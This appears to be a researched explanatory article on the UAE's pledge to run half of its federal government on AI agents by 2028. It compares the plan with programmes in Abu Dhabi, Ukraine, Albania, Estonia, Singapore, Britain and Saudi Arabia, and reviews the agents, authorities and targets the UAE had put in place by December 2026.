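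One of the UAE's rivals accepted the target as exceptional. Roman Kyslyi, Ukraine's chief AI officer, surveyed other governments in an August column, РБК-Україна's *Епоха AI-агентів*, and called the UAE's goal "extremely ambitious". He also specified that it covered *federal* sectors, services and operations, which many newspapers had missed. For the United States he could offer only a count: 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies in 2025. (DOGE did have a target, but in dollars.)

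Abu Dhabi had promised more than the federal government, and earlier. In August 2025, eight months before the federal announcement, the UAE Government (2025) described a plan to automate 100% of the emirate's government processes. The plan included more than 200 AI systems and AED 13 billion ($3.5 billion) for digital infrastructure. Abu Dhabi aimed to be "AI-native" by 2027, which roughly means designing its work around AI from the start.

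The federal government's claim to be first could still hold, for two reasons. Abu Dhabi's government runs one emirate, not a country. And a process can be automated without an AI agent, for example by a simple program that copies a passport number from one database to another.

Still, if both governments keep their promises, Abu Dhabi will have automated everything by the end of 2027, a few months before the federal government reaches half. The federal government could then be second to Abu Dhabi in the share of work automated.

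It is unclear whether Abu Dhabi will meet its deadline. In July 2026, with less than 18 months left, the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that 35,000 of its civil servants now had Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. Copilot can help an official write a letter, but the official still has the job of writing it. The department was aiming for more than 1,000 agents and was still setting up the "AI Factory" that would help to build them.

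Albania had also set a percentage and a date. In 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that AI would power 95% of public procurement by 2026, Tirfax News reported. Rama expected a system developed with Microsoft to be fully operational by the end of that year and to remove human contact from nearly every stage of government purchasing.

This target is higher than the UAE's and falls due sooner, but it covers only one function of government. It also shows that being the first to promise something proves little. In November 2026, only weeks before the deadline, Rama was still describing procurement run entirely by AI as an aim, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

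Manish Ranjan, the IDC analyst who spoke to Computer Weekly, expected the UAE's neighbours to follow it, and Saudi Arabia has moved partly in that direction. In July its data and AI authority was consulting the public on an "AI-First Policy". According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), the draft would make AI "the default consideration" for public services and operations, with human oversight. That wording would not necessarily require officials to adopt AI, and DGA Group's summary includes no percentage or deadline. The timing doesn't prove that the UAE inspired the policy, because Saudi officials may have begun work on it before April.

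Saudi Arabia does publish a percentage, but it measures readiness to adopt emerging technologies. Its Digital Government Authority found that 76% of government bodies were ready, up from 75% in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *76% of Saudi government now ready for emerging tech deployment*. The authority assessed 54 bodies this time and 49 the year before, so the added bodies alone could explain the one-point rise.

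The UAE was therefore probably the first country to promise that AI agents would do a fixed share of its national government's work by a fixed date. The most obvious comparable plans either covered less or gave no figure for the share. But nobody has searched every government's records, so an earlier plan may have been overlooked.

### The first to put agents to work?

Ukraine had an AI system that issued official documents seven months before the UAE's announcement. Diia, the country's portal and app for public services, added the assistant, Diia.AI, to its portal in September 2025. Fedorov, in *Diia.AI*, called it the world's first national AI agent to provide services instead of only answering questions, though as the minister in charge of it he had an interest in making that claim.

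The first service offered by Ukraine's assistant, Diia.AI, was an income certificate. The user types "Give me an income certificate" and receives it in their account and by email. In May 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation added the assistant to its app, with services for traffic fines and for adults' and children's residence certificates. For a fine, the assistant sends the driver a notice and a payment link. According to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), the system was then in public testing and "still learning".

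Issuing certificates is about the easiest work an agent can do. The information is already in a state register, and unlike some visa renewals, a certificate requires no decision.

The ministry's user figures also call for some caution. By March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant on the portal but had obtained only about 6,000 certificates, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. That is about three certificates for every hundred users, so most people were presumably asking questions or trying it out. The app attracted far more users, with the ministry counting 3 million in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*.

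If people used the app as they used the portal, 3 million users would mean about 90,000 documents. The actual number may be higher, because the app's assistant contacts drivers about their fines, while the portal's assistant only responded to people who visited it. Either way, the number of users is a poor guide to how many jobs the agent finished.

The ministry calls the assistant "proactive", but this too is partly still planned. In August the ministry was working on a feature that would use state records to tell people which programmes and payments they could claim. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that the ministry planned to launch the first such service by the end of 2026.

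Abu Dhabi went further with AutoGov, a feature of its TAMM app. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) launched it on 15 October 2025, a month after Diia.AI, as "the world's first AI public servant". It manages recurring tasks such as licence renewals, bill payments and medical appointments. According to Axios, AutoGov handles the paperwork and pays what a resident owes "without being asked".

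AutoGov is much closer to an AI agent than a system that produces a certificate on request is, because it has to detect that a licence is about to expire, start the renewal and pay for it. The resident may not have to do anything. However, the department did not announce how many renewals AutoGov had completed or how often it had paid the wrong bill. Axios relied largely on interviews with the director general of TAMM, who is unlikely to volunteer information about payment errors.

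TAMM also lets residents photograph a broken streetlight, and AI sends the report to the right office. That office cannot close the case until the resident confirms that the light works. A visa office could copy this safeguard. An agent that refused a family's visa would be easier to trust if it could not close the file while the family still disagreed.

Axios wrote in a "reality check" that the UAE's royal family controls government and business, so it could make changes that would be impossible in a democracy. This may be true of converting an entire government, but it is less true of launching individual agents, since Ukraine launched one while it had an elected parliament and was fighting a war on its territory.

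Albania's assistant, Diella, is older than either of these. It launched in January 2025 on e-Albania, the country's public services portal. By September it had helped issue about 36,600 documents, according to officials cited in Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*, which collects other outlets' reporting. That is six times as many as Diia.AI issued in its first six months, but "helped" could mean anything from producing the document to pointing someone to the right form.

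Diella became famous when Rama named it minister for public procurement on 11 September 2025. It was to assess every bid independently and make tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). When the government presented Diella to parliament that month, opposition members banged on their tables and the session ended after 25 minutes, Fortune (2025) reported. The Cabinet's programme still passed, with 82 votes in a chamber of 140.

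Diella has often spoken in public since then, though DW reported that other people may write the script. In November 2026, Diella presented a reform of government purchasing in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. These are a spokesperson's duties, and they don't show that software can judge a bid for a motorway. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that the government plans to add a second procurement assistant called Gjoni.

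The agency that developed Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns people at the agency, not Diella itself, but it weakens ZeroHedge's hope that software can remove corruption from government.

The UAE's federal government was not the first to deploy an agent, in any ordinary sense of the word. It could argue that Diia.AI and Diella are too simple to count because an agent should plan a series of steps. But AutoGov would still be an earlier example, and it belongs to the government of an emirate rather than the federal government.

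### Governments that began with the rules

BeInCrypto and The Deep Dive both mentioned Estonia as a possible rival, which was reasonable given its long record in digital government. The Deep Dive prematurely described Bürokratt, the Estonian state's virtual assistant, as a network that connects AI agents across agencies. Estonia launched Bürokratt in 2021, and by October 2025 it was running at 18 organisations, including the tax and police authorities, according to Apolitical's *Bürokratt*. It answers questions and passes users to staff when it cannot answer. Agents that could submit an application or make a booking are planned for later.

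Before taking that step, Estonia is working out what an agent should be allowed to do. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project that separates three kinds of permission: whether an agent may read information, whether it may act, and when a person must approve or sign.

In the visa example, a family might let an agent read its passport records. The agent would need separate permission to submit the application, and a parent might have to sign it. The family could withdraw its permission later. Under this design, the visa office should be able to trace each action to a responsible person or organisation, which is much of what Pagar and ORF's participants wanted from Gulf governments.

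The project runs from May 2026 to April 2028, so Estonia expects to finish its groundwork in the same month as the UAE's deadline for having half of its federal government run on agents.

The comparison is slightly unfair to both countries. Estonia's project is mainly about agents that deal with the state on behalf of residents and businesses, while the UAE's target concerns agents that work for the state. A government needs rules for both kinds, and in time a family's agent may well end up in a dispute with a ministry's.

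Estonia also claims a "first". In June its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to give agents official identity codes, which the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) presents as a world first. Together with Ukraine's first national agent and Abu Dhabi's first AI public servant, this shows that a government can nearly always be first if it defines the event narrowly enough.

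Singapore is preparing to give agents to about 150,000 public officers. Selected officers were testing the system in mid-2026, before a wider rollout later in the year, according to Newswav's *Singapore Builds Secure AI System for 150,000 Public Officers*. The government had also tried agents on business licences and on social assistance that involves several agencies. Safeguards stop the agents from deleting files or sending emails to people who should not receive them.

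Singapore's government technology agency is also building a register of who owns each agent and what it does, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*. If an agent mishandled a licence, officials could use the register to find the agent's owner. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants a human "backstop" to stay available for anyone who prefers to deal with a person, according to GovInsider's *Singapore’s digital minister talks AI agents for digital inclusion, tech sovereignty*.

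In November 2025 the Singaporean legislator Poh Li San asked in parliament what would happen to public servants whose jobs agents made redundant, and the digital ministry had to answer in writing (MDDI, 2025). This was another difference from the UAE, where foreign journalists and bloggers mostly had to guess at the answer.

Britain has moved slowly and published more about its results. In the 18 months to March 2026, it ran two public trials of GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about taxes, benefits and visas. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The team measured reliability, speed, safety, users' trust and accuracy, which the UAE's criteria for ministers omit.

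A chatbot that explains visas gives guidance but does not renew them. Britain's next project, an assistant for jobseekers, is still closer to guidance than to handling a case from start to finish. It is built with the American AI company Anthropic, whose engineers are to work beside civil servants so that the government can later maintain the system on its own. The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs* reports that the assistant will start with career advice, training and help in understanding support programmes, and that users will be able to opt out.

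In a more impressive British example, The Deep Dive reported that an agent called Bobbi, which answers questions for the police, resolved 82% of them in its first week without passing them to a person. That figure may overstate Bobbi's success, because it might also count people who gave up and closed the window.

Caution also has drawbacks. While Estonia works on permissions and Britain on trials, their residents still fill in forms that an agent could probably handle. The UAE may learn faster by using agents sooner.

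### The first at this scale?

The programmes differ so much that a single ranking would be misleading.

| Government | Target | Scope | What the AI does without a person | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE (federal) | 50% by April 2028 | Sectors, services and operations | Meant to complete whole procedures, but not discretionary decisions | Agents in use since May |
| Abu Dhabi | 100% of processes by 2027 | One emirate | Renews licences, pays bills | AutoGov launched, over 1,000 agents planned |
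| Ukraine | A place in the world's top three for public-sector AI by 2030 | A few services in Diia | Issues certificates, sends notices of fines | Public trial since September 2025 |
| Albania | 95% of procurement by the end of 2026 | Procurement | Helps issue documents; role in tenders unclear | Second assistant on the way |
| Estonia | None found | Chatbots at 18 organisations | Answers questions | Preparing rules for agents until 2028 |
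| Singapore | None found | About 150,000 public officers | Limited actions within set restrictions | Testing, with a wider rollout planned |
| United Kingdom | None found | GOV.UK | Answers questions | Two trials finished, jobseeker assistant planned |
| Saudi Arabia | None found in the draft policy | All public services and operations | Varies by agency | Draft policy, some agents in use |

The UAE's target is the broadest in the table and, apart from Abu Dhabi's, the most demanding. But "at this scale" could refer to several quantities, and the UAE does not rank first on all of them.

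The UAE cannot lead on the number of staff involved, because its federal government has 80,000 employees, about half the number of public officers Singapore plans to equip with agents. Kyslyi reported that Japan was introducing an AI platform for some 180,000 government workers at 39 agencies. That is more than twice the UAE's federal workforce, though Japan's platform is a weaker use of AI because it mostly helps workers draft documents and sort public comments.

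Ukraine has a good case for being ahead on users, with 3 million in a month, even if most of them asked for very little. The UAE may be ahead on the number of decisions, since Presight says it processes two million a day, but it is unclear how many of those an agent made or how many were federal.

The UAE's claim to be first is even weaker under a looser reading of "autonomous systems". If the term only means that no official checks each case, Australia met that definition in 2015 with Robodebt, a scheme that was later discredited.

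The UAE's strongest claim to being first is the share of government work it plans to give to agents. None of the foreign programmes in the table aims to give agents half of a national government's work, and most still give them a few services or none. If the UAE reaches 50% by April 2028, under a definition that requires agents to finish cases themselves, it will very likely be the first country to do so. The emirate of Abu Dhabi could get there before the federal government, but the first would still be in the UAE.

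In April 2026, only the claim about the target was true, and only for national governments. Headlines could accurately have called the UAE the first country to promise to run half its national government on agents. That is a real distinction, but any other government could have gained it by announcing the same target first.

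## What had the UAE put in place by the end of 2026?

By early December 2026, seven months into the two-year plan, the UAE's federal government had launched four AI agents, started training its employees and begun connecting ministries to a shared platform for agents. Searches found no official figures on how much work the agents did or how often they made mistakes.

Officials used the word "launch" for plans and workshops as well as working systems, so the table separates what they announced from what was in use.

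| Date | What officials announced | What was in use by early December | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | A project team in every federal body and a first list of services | Unclear | None found |
| 18 May | Training for 80,000 employees | Some courses | No count of people trained |
| 20 May | Four agents | Four agents | None found |
| June | An agentic service from each of 50 federal bodies | An inventory of government work, but no named service | None found |
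| 14 June | An AI and Data Authority | Unclear, though it had a chairman | None found |
| August and September | AI for strategy, policy and the Cabinet's own work | Unclear | None found |
| 23 November | Mira, an assistant for federal services | A public trial at a trade fair | None found |
| 25 November | An agentic AI strategy and the FedAI platform | Connections to ministries | Officials discussed results in private |

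### The first four agents

On 18 May the Cabinet told every ministry and federal body to form a team for the project, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. The minister or head of each body leads its team, which sets its own targets and indicators. The Cabinet also grades ministers on how well they adopt AI, so ministers have some say in the measures that affect how they are judged.

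The Cabinet approved a first list of services to move to agents, grouped into services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Its statement does not name the individual services. A visa renewal would fall under services for residents, but the family in the earlier example could not tell from the statement whether theirs was on the list.

At the same meeting, ministers approved the drafting of a law on AI in health care that would cover legal liability and patients' rights. The April announcement had not addressed liability, so this was an early sign that the Cabinet was considering it, at least for health care.

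Two days later, more than 400 ministers, federal leaders and media officials attended a retreat in Abu Dhabi, where the government launched its first agents. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes their jobs:

- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services.
- The tax agent helps to verify data and review tax cases.
- The "customer happiness" agent finds information for the staff who answer the public.
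- The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems.

These jobs are modest compared with the plan announced in April. Three of the agents seem to help employees with work they still do, and only the technical support agent "manages" anything. None of the descriptions mentions deciding a resident's case. The tax agent comes closest to exercising state power, because an audit can end in a large bill, but it is unclear whether the agent chooses which companies to audit or only checks their figures.

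All four would count towards the target if it includes AI-assisted work, as Mohamed Roushdy had suggested to Computer Weekly. If agents have to finish cases alone, perhaps only the technical support agent would count.

The only usage figures from the retreat concerned ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. Its chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, who is also the industry minister, said it had more than 115 agents in functions such as finance and auditing, and that its employees had built 3,000 models to support daily tasks. He also said use of agentic AI had reached 80% over 90 days, but it is unclear from the official account what this is a percentage of. ADNOC is also a poor guide to the ministries, because an oil company can change its own purchasing procedure, while a visa office may need several other government bodies to agree to a change.

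### What came of the 90-day sprint?

In June the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs held a workshop for more than 300 officials from over 50 federal bodies, Aletihad reported. The ministry gave each body 90 days to work on its own agentic service or operation.

Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* describes the goal in two ways. In one passage, each body must complete a "full agentic AI service launch". In another, it must select and design a service and begin implementing it. The second version better fits the official phases, which are choosing a service, designing how it should work and planning its implementation, so a ministry could finish all three on time and still have no working agent.

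The ministry told officials to favour procedures with many transactions, clear written rules and up-to-date data. This is sensible, and close to the advice from ORF's participants to begin with simple, frequent cases. But the ten priority areas for government operations were all internal, including human resources, legislative affairs and building maintenance, while services for the public had a separate track. An agent that schedules air-conditioning repairs could therefore count as progress without speeding up a public service such as issuing visas.

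The 90 days, counted from Aletihad's report on 10 June, ended on 8 September. The ministerial council that Sheikh Mansour chairs met the next day to review the first phase. That phase had focused on training and on listing, assessing and ranking the government's services, operations and tasks, according to the WAM text in Al Bayan. The council also looked at services that ministries were going to launch in the next phase. WAM did not mention how many of the 50 bodies had completed the sprint.

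In October, Al Bayan carried another WAM report on the council. Several national projects were still in development, and the council was discussing a plan to launch agents in phases.

The sprint therefore probably produced more designs than working services. Some ministries may have started using agents without announcing it, but the government has publicised most of the project's other steps, including its workshops.

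### An authority for AI and advisers for the Cabinet

On 14 June Sheikh Mohammed approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority and put Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, in charge. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, the authority took over the work of Al Olama's existing AI office, the national data office and the digital government section of the telecommunications regulator.

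A single authority could settle some of the disputes between ministries that slow the redesign of services. If the visa office and another body hold different versions of a passport record, the authority can set a common standard and check that both follow it.

However, the authority also leads the national AI strategy, oversees the delivery of digital services and promotes the digital economy, so it may have to decide whether to delay a faulty service it helped create. It reports to the Cabinet, which set the 50% target. In the United States, by contrast, the auditors who found errors in DOGE's claimed savings worked for Congress, not for the president who had created DOGE.

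In August the project turned to strategy and policy. More than 100 officials attended a workshop on using AI in seven areas of government, including foresight, performance and global competitiveness. New Kerala reported that Huda Al Hashimi, the deputy minister responsible for strategic affairs, called the workshop the operational start of deploying AI models in this work.

A few weeks later the Cabinet adopted an AI system for its own use. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes a Cabinet AI Advisor made up of 32 specialised AI advisers. They analyse policies and proposed laws, estimate their effects and make recommendations. Ministers can use them at any hour to follow up on decisions.

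The Cabinet also approved a system in which agents help it issue decisions. This might mean only that software prepares the documents and sends them to ministers, or it might mean that ministers approve an AI adviser's recommendation without discussing it at a meeting. The Cabinet said the system would have a "governed framework" but did not describe the rules.

### FedAI and Mira

On 25 November, seven months after it set the target, the Cabinet approved a strategy for reaching it. It also approved FedAI, the shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

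FedAI has a single secure point of access, and government bodies can share what they build on it. If the immigration authority made an agent that could read foreign passports, the labour ministry could use it too. The council had already discussed the results of connecting ministries to FedAI at its October meeting, so that work began before the Cabinet formally approved the platform.

Two days after the approval, officials announced the first 17 partners. They include Microsoft and other American companies, the UAE telecommunications group e&, and Arabic.AI, a local company that makes Arabic language models. Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026) reprints Arabic.AI's press release, which explains what the company will contribute but not which agents it will help build.

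The government also signed up nine companies, including Presight and Amazon Web Services, to help train its staff (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). The programme offers courses, workshops and labs, but Ata does not say how many people have completed any of them. If the government had trained nobody by the end of November, it would need to train about 4,700 people a month to reach 80,000 by April 2028. It had already trained some, so the required pace is lower.

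Mira is the part of the programme residents are most likely to notice. The government unveiled this "concierge agent" on 23 November and plans to open it to the public in March 2027 (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). Sheikh Mohammed said people would be able to ask for services in their own language and words. The Cabinet has told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira.

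In December, visitors to GITEX, a technology fair in Dubai, could try services from 27 federal bodies (Ata, 2026, *UAE residents can now test the future of government services at GITEX*). A trial at a fair can show whether people understand the assistant, but it is a weak test of how Mira would handle a family whose passport and lease spell their name differently.

Mira could make visa renewal close to what Varghese imagined in Gulf News, or it might only explain the procedure and open the right form, much as the government's existing chatbot does.

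### How will anyone know when it reaches 50%?

In its account of the November strategy, the Cabinet reworded the 50% target but did not define it. Half of "operations, services and procedures" would move to models "supported by" agentic AI, which would let ministries count services in which agents only assist. No definition published by early December settles whether the target refers to the number of services, the number of transactions or the amount of work.

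The May framework adds to the difficulty by letting each body's team choose its own indicators. If one ministry counts services and another counts transactions, nobody can add up their results.

The government probably has the information for a better definition, because officials spent the summer making an inventory of its work. They have not published the inventory, but the Cabinet released figures on ordinary digital services in September. In 2025, federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions across 1,633 services.

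These figures predate the agents, and no official has said that the 50% refers to them, but they give a rough idea of the task. Half would be about 817 services. If each of the 50 bodies in the sprint had launched one agent-run service, those would have made up about 3% of the total. To reach half by April 2028, the government would then have needed to convert about 40 more services a month.

If the target counts transactions instead, a few dozen very popular services might be enough to cover half of the 308 million.

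The strategy also sets new targets. The government wants to halve the time it takes to carry out operations and develop strategies, and to run at least 90% of its agentic models and systems inside secure government infrastructure. It also aims to improve the "quality and accuracy" of its output by 90%.

The April criteria for judging ministers did not include accuracy, so its inclusion here is welcome, but the 90% figure is hard to interpret. If a visa office decides 95 of every 100 cases correctly, it cannot make 90% more correct decisions, because that would be about 180 out of 100. The Cabinet may mean 90% fewer errors, which would reduce the office's mistakes from five in 100 to one in 200. Checking this would require knowing how many mistakes clerks made before the government introduced the agents, and the Cabinet did not provide that count.

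Sheikh Mohammed promised in September that the government's annual meetings, from 8 to 10 November, would review how well federal bodies were using AI. The Cabinet's account of its meeting two weeks later includes the new targets but no results from that review.

### Do humans lead now?

In April Sheikh Mohammed described AI models that could act without human intervention, but the principle behind the August workshop was "human leads, AI enables". The contrast suggests that the government had become more cautious.

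The slogan is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The workshop was about strategy and policy, which few people expected the government to hand over to software, so the principle does not necessarily apply to tasks such as visa renewals. The softer idea that AI would support decisions was also already in the April statement.

The bolder language also continued after April. At the May retreat, Al Olama spoke of systems with advanced capabilities for "independent thinking, planning, and execution". In June, Sheikh Mohammed described a government that "runs on data and agentic AI", and Middle East AI News still said the systems would carry out decisions without human intervention.

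Some texts described both autonomous agents and a continuing role for humans. *The UAE is on a journey* (2026), a May editorial in The National, said an agent could be left to do a job "with minimal supervision". A few paragraphs later, it assured readers that humans would remain central to public service.

The government's actions are better evidence than its statements. Its first agents mostly assist employees, and the December law prohibits AI from exercising discretionary powers. Both are more cautious than the "autonomous execution and decision-making" officials described in April. One likely reason is that officials were describing an ambition in April, but by the end of the year they had to describe particular systems and write rules for them. They may also have responded to criticism, but the public record does not show that they did.

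This caution may not last. Governments often start with assistants because assistants are safer, and the law appears to allow agents to decide routine cases that involve no discretion.

### Is the deadline still April 2028?

Two years from the announcement is 23 April 2028. But officials kept repeating "within two years", and counting from their later statements would give a later deadline. It would be August 2028 if counted from the August workshop, and October 2028 if counted from Al Olama's remark about "the coming two years", which Khalil reported from a panel discussion in Dubai. Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the crown prince of Dubai, used the phrase again on 27 November when he announced the FedAI partners.

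The Cabinet's account of the strategy gives no year for its targets. The government's own portal gives the deadline as "by 2028", which could mean by the start of that year or by the end of it.

April 2028 is still the best reading of the deadline. In the article that quotes Sheikh Hamdan, Gokulan dates the two-year target to April 2026, and searches found no official announcing an extension. People seem to repeat "within two years" as a stock phrase without working out the date it implies. If officials were still using it in 2027, that would suggest the deadline had moved.

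The dispute will probably be over only a few months, and a government that reached a well-defined 50% in October 2028 would still have done something remarkable. The National's editorial called the timetable ambitious and presented it as a chance to find out "what works and what doesn't", a more forgiving standard than the one Sheikh Mohammed set for his ministers.

### Who was still reporting on it?

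Foreign coverage fell after April. Most of the foreign reports found on the later steps came from India, Pakistan and Egypt. In Europe, the French newsletter Le Fil IA summarised the plan in August. Searches found no reports on these steps from Fox News, The Decoder or Charter 97, which had all covered the April announcement. Searches can miss articles, especially in languages other than English, but the difference from April is large.

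The text of the Indian reports on the August workshop came from WAM, the UAE's state news agency, not from independent reporting. Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026) credits "ANI/WAM". New Kerala's article has the same opening sentence but credits only the Indian agency ANI, so its readers had no way to know that the text came from WAM.

The comments under New Kerala's article contained more doubts than the article did. One asked how the UAE would protect sensitive data, and another wanted a fallback for when the AI failed, citing problems with Aadhaar, India's digital identity system. (The page showed five thoughtful comments after only 50 views, so it is hard to be sure that they all came from readers.)

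Coverage increased slightly in November. The Pakistani site Express News reported in Urdu that the UAE had introduced an AI assistant for government services, four months before the public could use it. Gulf News had used "launches" in its headline, but included the date.

CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) was more careful, saying that FedAI "will enable" government bodies to run agents on infrastructure they control. On the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, Faisal called the partners "17 of the world's biggest technology companies", which overstates the size of Arabic.AI. But Faisal was more modest than the Cabinet about the UAE's strategy for agentic AI in government, calling it the country's first rather than the world's first.

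The lack of interest is understandable, because the April announcement had a striking number and a claim to be first in the world, while most of the later news was about committees, training and software platforms. The government also published no results that a foreign editor could turn into a story. But the four agents launched in May were better evidence of what the UAE was doing than anything available in April. Someone who had read only the first reports would probably still imagine software running ministries, when most of the agents the government had described helped employees do their jobs.
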